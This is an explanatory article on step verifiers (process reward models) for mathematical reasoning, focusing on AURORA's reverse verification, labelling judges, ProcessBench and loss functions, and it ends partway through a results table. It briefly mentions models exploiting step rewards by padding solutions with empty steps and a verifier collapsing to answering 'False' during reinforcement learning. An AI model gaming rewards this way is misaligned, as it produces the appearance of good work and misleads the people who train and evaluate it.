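# Giving a step verifier the reference answer during training (reverse verification)

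## Step verifiers and reference answers

Language models solve mathematical problems by writing out their reasoning in steps. A step can be wrong even when the final answer is right, so researchers train a second model, called a step verifier or process reward model (PRM), to score each step. Reverse verification is a way of training the verifier in which its input includes the known correct answer for a random share of the training examples, so that it can compare the steps with the result they should lead to. The name comes from *AURORA* (2025), by Tan, Yao and colleagues. The known answer can make errors easier to find, but the verifier can also use it to score the steps by whether the solution ends at that answer, without checking the working.

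### Four solutions to one problem

A customer buys four pens at $3 each and two notebooks at $5 each, and pays with $50. The change is $28. Suppose a language model writes four candidate solutions for a verifier to judge.

| Candidate | Steps | Result | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10; 12 + 10 = 22; 50 − 22 = 28 | right | none |
| B | 4 × 3 = 14; 2 × 5 = 8; 14 + 8 = 22; 50 − 22 = 28 | right | step 1 |
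| C | 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10; 12 + 10 = 22; 50 − 22 = 38 | wrong | step 4 |
| D | 50 − 12 = 38; 38 − 10 = 28 | right | none |

Candidate B makes two errors that cancel, overstating the cost of the pens by $2 and understating the cost of the notebooks by $2. It is a right-answer flawed solution, meaning it reaches the correct result through at least one wrong step. Candidate D uses a different but valid method, subtracting the cost of the pens and then the cost of the notebooks. The number 38 is a mistake in C but a correct intermediate value in D, so a verifier has to track what each number represents.

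### What each kind of verifier judges

An outcome verifier judges only whether the final answer is right. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early one for GSM8K, the paper's collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. Letting the verifier pick the best of 100 new samples helped about as much as making the solving model thirty times larger. They also pointed out that this labelling wrongly counts a solution like B as correct.

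A step verifier scores a solution after every step. Given the problem *x* and the steps so far, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ, it outputs a score *r*ᵢ = *V*(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ) between 0 and 1. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) trained its verifier on labels that mark whether all the steps so far are correct. Under that rule, A gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and C gets 1, 1, 1, 0, while B gets four zeros, although its third and fourth lines contain no bad arithmetic. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) stopped labelling at the first wrong step, so B would have received only one label.

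The two kinds of verifier can behave similarly despite being trained on different labels. Uesato's group also trained a verifier that made a prediction after each step but learned only from final answers. To their surprise, its predictions agreed more with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. They warned that this might be specific to GSM8K, where the problems are easy and solutions with right answers seldom contain wrong steps.

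Some step verifiers output only a number for each step. Others write out a check in words before giving a verdict, which takes more computing time but can require far fewer labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier of the second kind on about 8,000 step labels. On a standard test of error-finding, it beat a number-only verifier trained on about 712,000 labels.

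### Choosing, searching and training

The most common use of a verifier is to choose among samples. In this method, called best-of-*N*, a model writes *N* solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and the solution with the highest score is chosen. A step verifier scores each step, so it first has to combine those scores into one. Lightman's group multiplied them, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took the lowest. If every step of A and D scores 0.95, multiplying gives 0.81 for A's four steps and 0.90 for D's two, so D is chosen only because it is shorter. Taking the lowest score gives both solutions 0.95.

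Lightman's group found that step verifiers had a clear advantage on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their best one picked a right answer for 78.2% of the test problems, and its lead over both an outcome verifier and a simple majority vote grew with the number of samples. The gains in *Math-Shepherd* were smaller. Choosing among 256 samples from one 70-billion-parameter model, the outcome verifier reached 40.4% on MATH problems and the step verifier 44.5%; for a second model the figures were 45.3% and 47.0%. In some recent work the lead over voting is small. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares ways of choosing among 16 samples on four benchmarks of questions about images. Majority voting averaged 54.3%, an ordinary step verifier 55.0% and the paper's improved verifier 56.5%. More samples can also hurt, because a larger pool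 is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Cobbe's group saw performance fall beyond about 400 samples.

Because a step verifier can score an unfinished solution, it can also guide a search. The model proposes several next steps, the verifier scores them, and the model continues from the best. With candidate C, this search could discard "50 − 22 = 38" and keep the three good steps before it. Khalifa's group used a version that keeps several partial solutions at once, and their small written-out verifier beat the number-only one by about five percentage points on MATH problems. But in early trials, Uesato and colleagues found that selecting after every step gave one to two percentage points more wrong answers than ranking finished solutions.

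A verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries solutions and shifts towards those that score well. A step verifier gives rewards throughout a solution, rather than only at the end as an outcome verifier does. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each type. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the outcome verifier and to 84.1% with the step verifier; on MATH, it rose from 28.6% to 31.3% and 33.0%, respectively.

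Final-answer accuracy does not fully measure what a step verifier is meant to improve, because it counts a solution with a wrong step as a success if the final answer is correct. Uesato's group therefore had people read the solutions with correct answers and count those that contained a wrong step. The share was 12.4% for a model trained with final-answer checks, 5.5% for one trained with an outcome verifier's scores instead, and 3.8% for one trained on worked solutions and then with a step verifier. The readers disagreed often enough that the first figure could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, so the direction of the differences is more trustworthy than their sizes.

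Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, note that labelling every step costs several times as much as labelling one result. They also judge step rewards easier to exploit than result rewards, for instance by padding a solution with empty but harmless steps. Even so, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies a step verifier outside mathematics, to data analysis, and lists others for web navigation and software engineering.

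### ProcessBench

Best-of-*N* results are weak evidence of whether a verifier can find an error, so *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve language models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the verifier must give the position of the first error or declare every step correct. The benchmark counts steps from 0 and uses −1 for "no error", so the correct responses are −1 for candidates A and D, 0 for B and 3 for C.

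The task stops at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as errors. B's third line, 14 + 8 = 22, is correct arithmetic on wrong inputs, so it could reasonably be marked right or wrong. Experts had difficulty agreeing even on first errors. A solution entered the benchmark only if three experts agreed, with at most five consulted, and about 30% of solutions were dropped. The benchmark therefore leans towards solutions that experts could agree on.

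A verifier that outputs scores needs a cut-off before it can be tested on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, counts the first step scoring below 0.5 as the error and treats the solution as error-free if no step scores below 0.5.

The benchmark then computes two accuracies, *a* on flawed solutions and *b* on sound ones, and combines them in their harmonic mean, the F1 score:

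F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A verifier that is right on 60% of the flawed solutions and 80% of the sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / 1.4, or 68.6%, compared with an ordinary average of 70%. The gap widens as the two accuracies move apart. For example, a verifier that approves everything scores 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on sound ones, which gives an average of 50% but an F1 of zero. On a flawed solution, the verifier gets credit only for identifying the exact position of the error, so blaming C's third step earns nothing even though C is wrong.

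The annotations also show that solutions like candidate B are common on harder problems. Among these models' solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a correct answer was therefore weak evidence that the working was correct.

Across the benchmark's four collections, 521 of the 2,221 flawed solutions end in the right answer and 1,700 in a wrong one. A verifier could miss the error in every solution like B and still be right on about three quarters of the flawed solutions. A good F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier catches errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

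### Where a reference can enter

A reference answer is the known correct result of a problem without any working, which here is $28. A reference solution includes the working, such as the four lines of candidate A. The answer alone shows that C went wrong somewhere, but it does not contradict anything in B's first line. A reference solution does, because it has 12 where B has 14. However, a judge comparing D with the reference solution line by line might reject a valid step, because the value 38 appears nowhere in that solution. Lightman and colleagues gave their human labellers the answers but withheld the solutions to avoid biasing the labellers towards one path. Uesato and colleagues had shown their labellers the full solution.

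A reference can enter at three places:

- **When someone labels the steps.** The labeller may be a person, a program or a language model, here called the labelling judge. The reference shapes the labels, but the verifier that learns from them need never receive it.
- **In the verifier's own input during training.** The score becomes *r*ᵢ = *V*(*x*, *y*\*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ), where *y*\* is the reference. This is reverse verification.
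- **In the verifier's input at use.** Somebody must already have the answer. That holds when a model is practising on problems with an answer key, and fails when a user brings a new question. Running the verifier without a reference is reference-free use.

Whether to use the reference answer for labeling, as an input in training, and as an input at use are separate decisions. A team can use the reference to label steps but train a verifier that never receives it, or include it in training and leave it out at use. Tan and colleagues use it at all three stages, though it is optional at the last, and their method needs only final results, not worked solutions. When a reference is available at use, a simple program can determine that C's result is wrong and the other three are right. A step verifier can also locate C's error and detect that B is flawed despite its correct result.

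"Reverse" and "backward" verification have other meanings in the literature, and these involve no reference answer. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, treat the candidate's own answer as a fact, hide a number in the problem, and test whether a model can recover that number. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, combine this check with majority voting in a method called FOBAR. Their example asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The wrong answer, 23, received 24 of 40 votes, but working back from it gives a sum of 75, while the correct answer, 21, gives 69. In the shop problem, if the $50 is hidden, C's change of $38 implies a payment of $60, so C fails. B passes because the check does not examine its working.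 Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, reverse the reading order instead. Their verifier, BiPRM, scores each step once from the steps before it and once from the steps after it, then blends the two scores.

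## Labelling reasoning steps with the reference in view

A step verifier learns from labelled steps, and labelling them well is laborious because somebody has to follow every line of the working. Lightman and colleagues gathered 1,085,590 human step labels on 101,599 solutions for their PRM800K dataset and kept about 800,000. For the main phase, they admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' markings at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. They then mixed 10 to 20 further test problems into each round and removed labellers whose quality dropped too far.

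There are two common ways to automate step labelling, and both use the known answer. One is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step, while a program counts how often the result matches the reference answer. *Verifier-guided* methods still depend on such labels, which *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes as common because they need no human marking. However, the model has to write a lot of text to produce them. The other way is to give a judge model the finished solution alongside the reference and have it mark every step. A fairly small model can do this because it does not have to solve the problem unaided, and it reads each solution instead of completing it repeatedly.

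### What Lightman's labellers could see

Lightman's group showed their labellers the final answer but no worked solution. The answer sometimes helped labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. In the shop problem, a labeller who misreads the price of the notebooks and expects $30 in change would notice the mistake on seeing that the answer is $28. The labeller would still have to judge candidate D by its own logic, with no other solution to compare it with.

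The labellers chose among three labels. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step is all of that and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. "The customer buys six items" would be neutral because it is true but does not help to find the change.

PRM800K contains little evidence on how people treat a flawed solution when they can see that its answer is right. In the main phase, the researchers picked solutions with wrong answers that their current verifier had rated highly, so a labeller who could see the reference answer usually knew there was a mistake to find. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, so few of them could have resembled candidate B.

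### How AURORA labels a step

Tan and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a language model. They took problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition mathematics, and had several open models answer them under different prompts. The prompts were the bare question, the question with an instruction to think step by step, and the question with an instruction to analyse the problem first. The models ranged from 8 to 72 billion parameters, and two of them write long solutions in which they go back and correct themselves. Tan and colleagues deliberately varied the solutions because a verifier trained on one model's solutions may do worse on another's. The main text lists five models and two prompts, but the appendix lists seven models and three prompts. The procedure produced 690,000 training samples.

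Tan's group next divided each solution into steps. Most earlier work cut the text at line breaks or punctuation, but models format their answers differently from one another, and an equation spread over four lines can turn into four "steps". The group instead had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide the text by meaning, so that each step reaches an intermediate conclusion. The model had to keep the original wording, which the researchers could check automatically.

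The same model then served as the labelling judge. Its prompt casts it as a mathematics teacher grading an exam, with the problem, a "standard answer" and the student's numbered steps. It returns a list with a 1 for each correct step and a 0 for each incorrect one. Three of the rules matter here:

- A student may use a different approach. If the reasoning is sound and the final answer matches, the judge should accept it.
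- A step that is wrong because of an error in the previous step counts as wrong, even if its own calculation is right.
- A step that relies on an irrelevant or inapplicable result counts as wrong, even if that result is true.

B should receive four zeros and D only ones, as under Uesato's rule. The method needs only final results, but the prompt's slot for the reference is labelled "ground truth solution", so it is unclear how much of the working the judge was given.

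A single run of the judge is unreliable, so the researchers combined many. They wrote *H* judging prompts and ran each one *G* times with some randomness. Some prompts include a worked example. Another repeats the instructions after the student's solution, a technique called re-reading. Some let the judge explain itself before giving its marks, and others demand only the list. For each prompt they took the majority verdict over the *G* runs, and then averaged the *H* verdicts:

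*r*ᵢ = (1/*H*) × Σₕ mode(*r*ᵢ⁽ʰ'¹⁾, …, *r*ᵢ⁽ʰ'ᴳ⁾)

Here *r*ᵢ is the label for step *i*, and the mode is the more frequent of 0 and 1. The result is a soft label, a fraction between 0 and 1. The paper mentions three judging prompts in one place but prints four in another, and it does not give *G*.

Suppose that *H* = 4 and *G* = 5, and take the third step of candidate B, 14 + 8 = 22, whose label should be 0. The judge might mark it as follows (the votes are invented):

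| Prompt | Five runs | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The soft label is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. A hard label, the majority of the four verdicts, would be 0 and would hide the disagreement. Averaging all twenty runs directly would give 7/20, or 0.35.

Tan's group tested the labels by running the judge on UniversalBench, their own set of 1,849 solutions with human labels throughout. The four prompts reached F1 scores between 0.756 and 0.769. Hard labels scored 0.765, below the best single prompt, and soft labels scored 0.800. Soft labels are averages, so they need a cut-off, and the paper does not say which one the group used for this test. Some of the gain may come from that choice.

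Voting only helps against mistakes that vary from run to run. If the judge wrongly passes a step in 30% of independent runs, a majority of five passes it about 16% of the time. If the judge wrongly passes it in 60% of runs, the majority passes it about 68% of the time, so voting makes the label worse. Averaging over prompts helps when different prompts produce different mistakes, but every prompt contains the same reference. If the matching $28 at the end of B leads the judge to approve the step under all four prompts, the soft label is 1, with no sign of a problem.

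### Critiques and comparisons

Before AURORA, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gave a judge a reference solution to produce training data for a verifier called GenRM. GenRM writes out a check of a solution and ends with a yes or no on the whole solution, so it needs example checks rather than step labels. Asking a model for checks and keeping those with the right verdict is the simplest way to get them, but many of the checks kept this way were poor, since a blind guess is right half the time. The researchers therefore showed the model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, a second solution with the right final answer and told it to use that solution to find any wrong step in the first.

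This is known as reference-guided grading. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on reference-guided checks picked a correct answer for 91.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 87.8% for one trained on unguided checks. The verifier never received the reference, so it took the same kind of input in training and in use.

The reference in GenRM could be any model-written solution that reached the right result, so a solution like B could serve as one. Because wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer, the researchers kept checks only from solutions where more than half of the checks agreed with a program that compares final answers. If most checks accept B, those checks stay in the training data. If most reject it, B is dropped, which prevents the verifier from learning that B is right but also removes an example from which it could have learned to catch B's errors.

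*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, AAAI 2026) labels steps by comparing each candidate with a full reference solution. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in the labelling tests, receives the question, the reference solution, the candidate and five graded examples. In a single pass, it names the reference steps that match each candidate step, explains its reasoning, gives the type of any error and marks the step correct or incorrect. A candidate step may match several reference steps. For example, a candidate that writes 50 − (12 + 10) = 28 on one line has merged the last two lines of A, so the judge has to compare that line with both.

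The single pass takes less computation. On MATH problems it used an average of 4,591 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), while labelling by sampled continuations used 10,569. The two methods were about equally accurate against hand-made labels, with 87.5% and 87.3% on 30 GSM8K solutions, and 76.2% and 76.4% on 56 MATH solutions.

SPARE's judge and sampled continuations made different mistakes, though. Among steps that corresponded to a single reference step, the judge caught 70% of the wrong ones and passed 84% of the right ones. Sampled continuations caught 85% of the wrong steps but passed only 67% of the right ones. Nearly a third of the wrong steps therefore went into SPARE's training data marked as correct, even though the judge had a complete worked solution to compare them with. In one such case, the problem asked for the 100th decimal digit of 6/7,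 whose digits repeat as 857142. The judge approved the candidate's claim that the sixth digit is 0, although the reference gave the repeating digits.

The verifiers that Rizvi and colleagues trained on these labels were better at approving sound solutions than at finding errors. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, their 3-billion-parameter verifier approved 89.2% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 16.0% of the flawed ones. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K scored 90.1% and 48.0%, but it was larger and had about six times as many training examples, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The labels helped slightly in choosing answers. With 20 samples per problem on 500 MATH problems, a majority vote was right 23.4% of the time. Weighting the votes by an outcome verifier's scores raised this to 23.8%, and weighting them by the scores of SPARE's step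 verifier raised it to 24.1%.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, returned to written critiques with a method called Mirror-Critique. A 7-billion-parameter model sees a problem, the correct solution and a candidate that may be right or wrong, and writes a numbered critique of the candidate. It must not mention the correct solution, because the verifier trained on the critiques will not have one. Each critique ends by judging the candidate's final answer "True" or "False", and the researchers discarded critiques whose judgement was wrong.

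Some of the remaining critiques reached the right verdict with faulty content. When people read samples of 30, they judged 80.0% of the critiques accurate in one sample and 76.7% in another. The filter also works badly for candidates like B, whose final answer is correct despite two errors. It rejects a critique that finds both errors and concludes "False", but keeps one that overlooks both and concludes "True".

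The critiques nevertheless produced useful verifiers after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Yang's group used these verifiers to weight the votes among 16 solutions per problem on five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 55.7% with plain majority voting to 58.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, and from 61.8% to 63.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. During reinforcement learning, when about 75% of the candidates were wrong, the verifier soon learned to answer "False" to nearly everything, so the researchers had to balance correct and incorrect candidates.

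### How the reference can bias a label

A judge that has only the answer is likely to be too lenient with B. The last line agrees with the reference and the third line contains the correct total, so half of the solution looks right when working backwards from $28. AURORA's rules tell the judge to fail these lines, but the judge may not apply them. How often this happens is unknown. Tan's group do not report how accurate their labels are on flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and Rizvi's group do not report label accuracy separately for right and wrong final answers. The bias would do most harm on hard problems, where solutions with right answers more often contain wrong steps.

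A full reference solution makes B easier to catch but may get D wrongly marked incorrect. The judging prompt in the extended version of *SPARE* (2025) labels a step incorrect if it "doesn't match" the reference or is factually wrong in light of the reference and the question. D's first line, 50 − 12 = 38, matches nothing in A. Rizvi's group intend their method to accept valid alternatives, and the prompt tells the judge to consult the question when no reference step fits. The judge should therefore accept the line if it works out from the question that 38 is what remains after paying for the pens. If it only compares the line with A, it can mark the line incorrect under the error category "no step match".

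AURORA's first rule protects D more directly, but only if the reference is correct. If the answer key gave the change as $26, neither A nor D would match it, which could lead the judge to look for an error in correct working. Rizvi's group note that the quality of their labels depends on the quality of the reference solutions. They tested only clean references and left the effect of faulty ones to future work.

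### Valid steps and useful steps

Some disagreements between labels are not mistakes by the judge, because "correct step" can mean several things. Candidate B separates three of them:

| Step of B | Is everything sound so far? | Does the step follow from the lines before it? | Will accurate work from here reach $28? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 14 | no | no | no |
| 2 × 5 = 8 | no | no | yes |
| 14 + 8 = 22 | no | yes | yes |
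| 50 − 22 = 28 | no | yes | yes |

After the first line, a model that makes no further mistakes will add 10 for the notebooks, get 24 and arrive at $26. After the second line, it will arrive at the correct answer, $28. A label based on sampled continuations would therefore mark 2 × 5 = 8 as a good step, because it happens to cancel the earlier error. Conversely, a valid step in a hard problem may be labelled bad because the model cannot finish the solution from there. That may be one reason why sampled continuations rejected a third of the right steps in SPARE's comparison.

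Tan and colleagues describe their labels in both ways. According to their introduction, the judges decide whether the steps lead to the correct answer, but the prompts instruct them to decide whether each step is correct and to count inherited errors as wrong. The judges receive only the prompts, so AURORA's labels are meant to follow the first column of the table. That suits a verifier meant to find errors. The last column has some appeal for guiding a search because it favours whatever leads to the right answer, but a verifier trained on it would learn to reward B's second mistake.

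## Reverse verification: the reference as an input to the verifier

Tan and colleagues trained a step verifier, Universal-PRM-7B, to reproduce the labelling judge's scores, and supplied the reference answer in about half of the training examples. The trained verifier can therefore run with or without a reference.

### The verifier's input

The verifier's score for step *i* is

*r̄*ᵢ = *R*(*x*, *α* · *y*\*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ), with *α* ~ Bernoulli(*p*)

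Here *x* is the question, *y*\* the reference, *y*₁ to *y*ᵢ the steps so far, and *R* the verifier. The bar over *r* distinguishes the verifier's prediction from the label *r*ᵢ. The random switch *α* is 1 with probability *p* (the reference rate) and 0 otherwise. The input includes the reference only when *α* is 1.

Multiplying a piece of text by 0 or 1 is just notation, and code on the model page for infly's *Universal-PRM-7B* shows what happens in practice (infly is the Shanghai company where Tan works). The code adds a line beginning "The reference answer is:" to the question. The line ends with the reference answer, which would be 28 for the shop problem, or with a statement that there is none if nobody has supplied one. The input always indicates explicitly which case applies, so the verifier could learn to score steps differently in each.

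The method needs only the final result, but the slot can hold more. In the example on the model page, about buying vegetable seeds, the slot contains a complete worked solution.

Tan and colleagues argue that other step verifiers don't use the correct result, even though it is often available in mathematics and programming. A verifier that has this result can compare the intermediate steps with the outcome they should produce, which the researchers expect will make the step scores more accurate. "Reverse" refers to checking the steps backwards from the known result.

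The verifier started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to solve mathematical problems, so it can do some of the checking by solving parts of the problem itself. infly's published code runs the model once for every step, adding one more step to the text each time, and takes one score from each run. Other step verifiers need less computation. The one in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts a marker after every step and reads all the scores from a single run. For a ten-step solution, infly's code processes the question and reference ten times and 55 steps in total, counting repeats, while the marker method processes the question and each of the ten steps once.

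### The loss

Training adjusts a verifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Step verifiers usually learn with cross-entropy, which for one step is −[*r* ln *r̄* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r̄*)]. Tan and colleagues used squared error instead, averaged over the *N* steps of a solution:

*L* = (1/2*N*) × Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*ᵢ)²

AURORA uses squared error because its labels are fractions, the averaged votes of several judging prompts. The researchers expected this loss to bring the predictions closer to these soft labels and make learning more robust.

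Fractional labels do not require squared error, because both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the label. The losses differ in how heavily they penalise large errors. For a step labelled 0.25, raising the prediction from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.13 to the squared error and about 1.7 to the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one badly wrong label can have a large effect on the verifier. Squared error limits that effect, which may be what "robustness" means here.

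Neither of the paper's two ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a method) tests the choice of loss, and evidence from other work is mixed. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the bidirectional verifier BiPRM, also trained left-to-right verifiers with cross-entropy and with squared error. Squared error did better in 16 of 18 best-of-*N* comparisons. On ProcessBench, however, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier averaged 28.7 with cross-entropy and 21.3 with squared error. Squared error scored higher on the easy GSM8K problems but lower on the other three collections.

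Earlier step verifiers also used squared error. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one verifier on soft labels with squared error and another on hard labels with cross-entropy, and both averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. When they filtered out examples with unreliable labels, hard labels did much better than soft ones. Their soft labels were the shares of sampled continuations that reached the right answer, so the finding may not apply to AURORA's averaged votes.

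How Universal-PRM-7B computes its scores also affects how to read them. When the trained verifier runs, Tan's group pass its raw output through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If they trained the raw output to match the labels, a perfect step should have a raw output of 1 and score 0.731, while a plainly wrong step should have a raw output of 0 and score 0.5. The example on infly's model page fits this reading, since the five steps of a correct solution score between 0.727 and 0.738.

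On that reading, the scores are not probabilities, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 would pass nearly every step. Tan and colleagues chose their cut-off using validation data, a separate set of examples for tuning. Multiplying the scores to rank whole solutions would also be a mistake, because candidate A's four perfect steps would give about 0.29 and candidate D's two about 0.53.

### What the verifier has at each step

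When scoring step *i*, the verifier has the question, steps 1 to *i*, and perhaps the reference, but none of the later steps. Candidates A and C have the same first three lines, so they must receive the same first three scores, even though A ends at $28 and C at $38. Zhang and colleagues express this property of left-to-right verifiers by setting the derivative of an earlier step's score with respect to a later step to zero.

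The verifier can compare the candidate's answer with the reference only once that answer appears, usually in the last step but sometimes slightly earlier. In infly's seed example, the answer of $3200 first appears in step four, and step five repeats it. Before the answer appears, the verifier can use the reference only to judge whether the work seems to be heading for the right result. In the shop problem, it could subtract $28 from $50 and infer that the purchases should cost $22.

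| Step | Candidate B | Candidate C | What the reference, $28, adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 3 = 14 | 4 × 3 = 12 | nothing by itself |
| 2 | 2 × 5 = 8 | 2 × 5 = 10 | in both, the two costs add up to the required 22 |
| 3 | 14 + 8 = 22 | 12 + 10 = 22 | both totals equal the required 22 |
| 4 | 50 − 22 = 28 | 50 − 22 = 38 | B's result matches and C's does not |

Through the first three steps, the reference supports B, which has already gone wrong twice, as much as it supports C, which is still correct. It even supports B's second error, because 8 is the amount needed to bring the total to 22.

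In principle, the verifier could use the reference to find the error in B's first line. If the pens cost $14, the notebooks must cost $8 for the change to be $28, but two notebooks at $5 cost $10. This takes more arithmetic than checking 4 × 3, which doesn't require the reference. The reference is more useful for C, whose only error is in the final answer. The mismatch between 38 and 28 is immediate evidence that the fourth line is wrong, even if the verifier makes a mistake in checking the subtraction.

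Reading from left to right also limits the harm a matching answer can do. When the verifier scores 4 × 3 = 14, it has not yet read B's final $28, so the match cannot raise that line's score. The match could still raise the score of the last line, and the expected total could raise the score of the third. Neither effect would change the ProcessBench result if the first line had already received a low score, because ProcessBench tests only whether the verifier finds the first error.

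AURORA's labelling judge read the complete solution and the reference before marking any step, while the verifier has to predict those marks from the steps so far. Suppose four solutions are identical up to and including the line 12 + 10 = 22. The judge passes that line in the three solutions that continue correctly, but wrongly fails it in the fourth because that solution ends at $38. The verifier cannot tell the four apart at that line, so its squared error is lowest if it predicts the average label, 0.75.

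### Verifiers that read the whole solution first

Scoring from the steps so far suits search because, as Li and colleagues point out, a verifier used during generation has to judge a partial solution before its continuation exists. Other verifiers run only after the solution is complete, so that they can use later steps to judge earlier ones.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier of this kind that uses no reference. For each step, the verifier receives the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps. It writes an analysis of whether the step is valid in itself, agrees with the earlier steps and still serves the question, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. It then gives a verdict of correct or incorrect.

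The verifier was much better at locating the first error when it could see the later steps. Without them, it put the error in the right place in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. With them, it put the error in the wrong place in 15.7% of cases. The researchers attribute much of this improvement to solutions that take a detour and then return to the right path. A verifier that sees only the steps so far tends to mark the detour as the first error, while one that also sees the later steps can recognize that they make good use of it.

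Neither candidate B nor C takes a detour, so seeing later steps helps less with them. When GPRM judges B's first line, it can check how the third line uses the 14, but that line adds 14 and 8 correctly, so the verifier still has to check 4 × 3 to find the mistake. If it does, its verdict stays in the input for the remaining lines, which should help it recognise that 14 + 8 = 22 uses a wrong number. In a separate comparison, verifiers found the first error but went wrong on later steps in 45.1% of cases without recorded verdicts and 35.5% with them. Candidate C's 38 is in the input from the beginning, but without a reference the verifier has to check the subtraction to see that it is wrong.

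Giving a whole-solution verifier the reference would help it detect the error in C but could lead it to overlook the error in B. For C, the mismatch between 38 and 28 would show that something was wrong before the verifier judged any step. The verifier would still have to locate the error, and might mark one of the three good steps as wrong. For B, the final answer matches the reference, so the verifier could accept 4 × 3 = 14 despite the error. AURORA's labelling judge faces this risk directly. The verifier trained on its labels does not, but it can still learn the bias if those labels are too lenient.

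Reading ahead requires no extra generation in best-of-*N*, because the solutions are already complete. In a step-by-step search, Zhang and colleagues have to extend every proposed step into a full solution before GPRM can judge it. AURORA's verifier does not need these extensions. However, the people most likely to have reference answers are those training a model on problems with an answer key, and they often have finished solutions to score, so the verifier could read the whole solution first.

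BiPRM is a compromise that requires less compute. It scores a finished solution in both directions at once and takes only about 5% longer than an ordinary verifier. Zhang and colleagues found that the forward pass was better on late steps and the backward pass on early ones, as one would expect, since each has read more of the solution by then. BiPRM raised the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier's average ProcessBench score across three training losses from 24.6 to 30.2.

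### UniversalBench

Tan and colleagues tested Universal-PRM-7B on ProcessBench and on their own benchmark, UniversalBench. They considered ProcessBench insufficient because it has few very long solutions and because it tests only whether a verifier finds the first error, not whether it recognises that a solution has recovered from a mistake. Recovery matters in reinforcement learning, where a verifier may have to supply a reward for every step.

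To build UniversalBench, the researchers had seven models solve problems from GSM8K, MATH and a collection of olympiad problems. They added problems from the AMC and AIME, which are American school contests, and from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A language model divided the solutions into steps by meaning, as it had for the training data. Human annotators then selected solutions of moderate difficulty, keeping a balance between good and bad reasoning. Four of the benchmark's seven categories contain long solutions in which the model reflects on and revises its work, and the other three contain conventional short ones.

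UniversalBench reports a weighted F1 score, which is not comparable with the F1 score on ProcessBench. Weighted F1 is usually the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps, weighted by how common each kind is. A verifier that approves every step would score zero on ProcessBench, but its weighted F1 would be 33% if half of the steps were correct and 71% if four fifths were.

### Scores with and without the reference

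The ablation of reverse verification compares Universal-PRM-7B's scores with and without the reference at test time. The table also shows the paper's five baselines, none of which takes a reference. Each benchmark score is an average over that benchmark's categories, in per cent.

| Verifier | Reference supplied at test time | ProcessBench | UniversalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | no | 31.5 | 41.4 |
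| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | no | 28.4 | 37.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | no | 42.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | no | 56.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | no | 73.5 | 65.6 |
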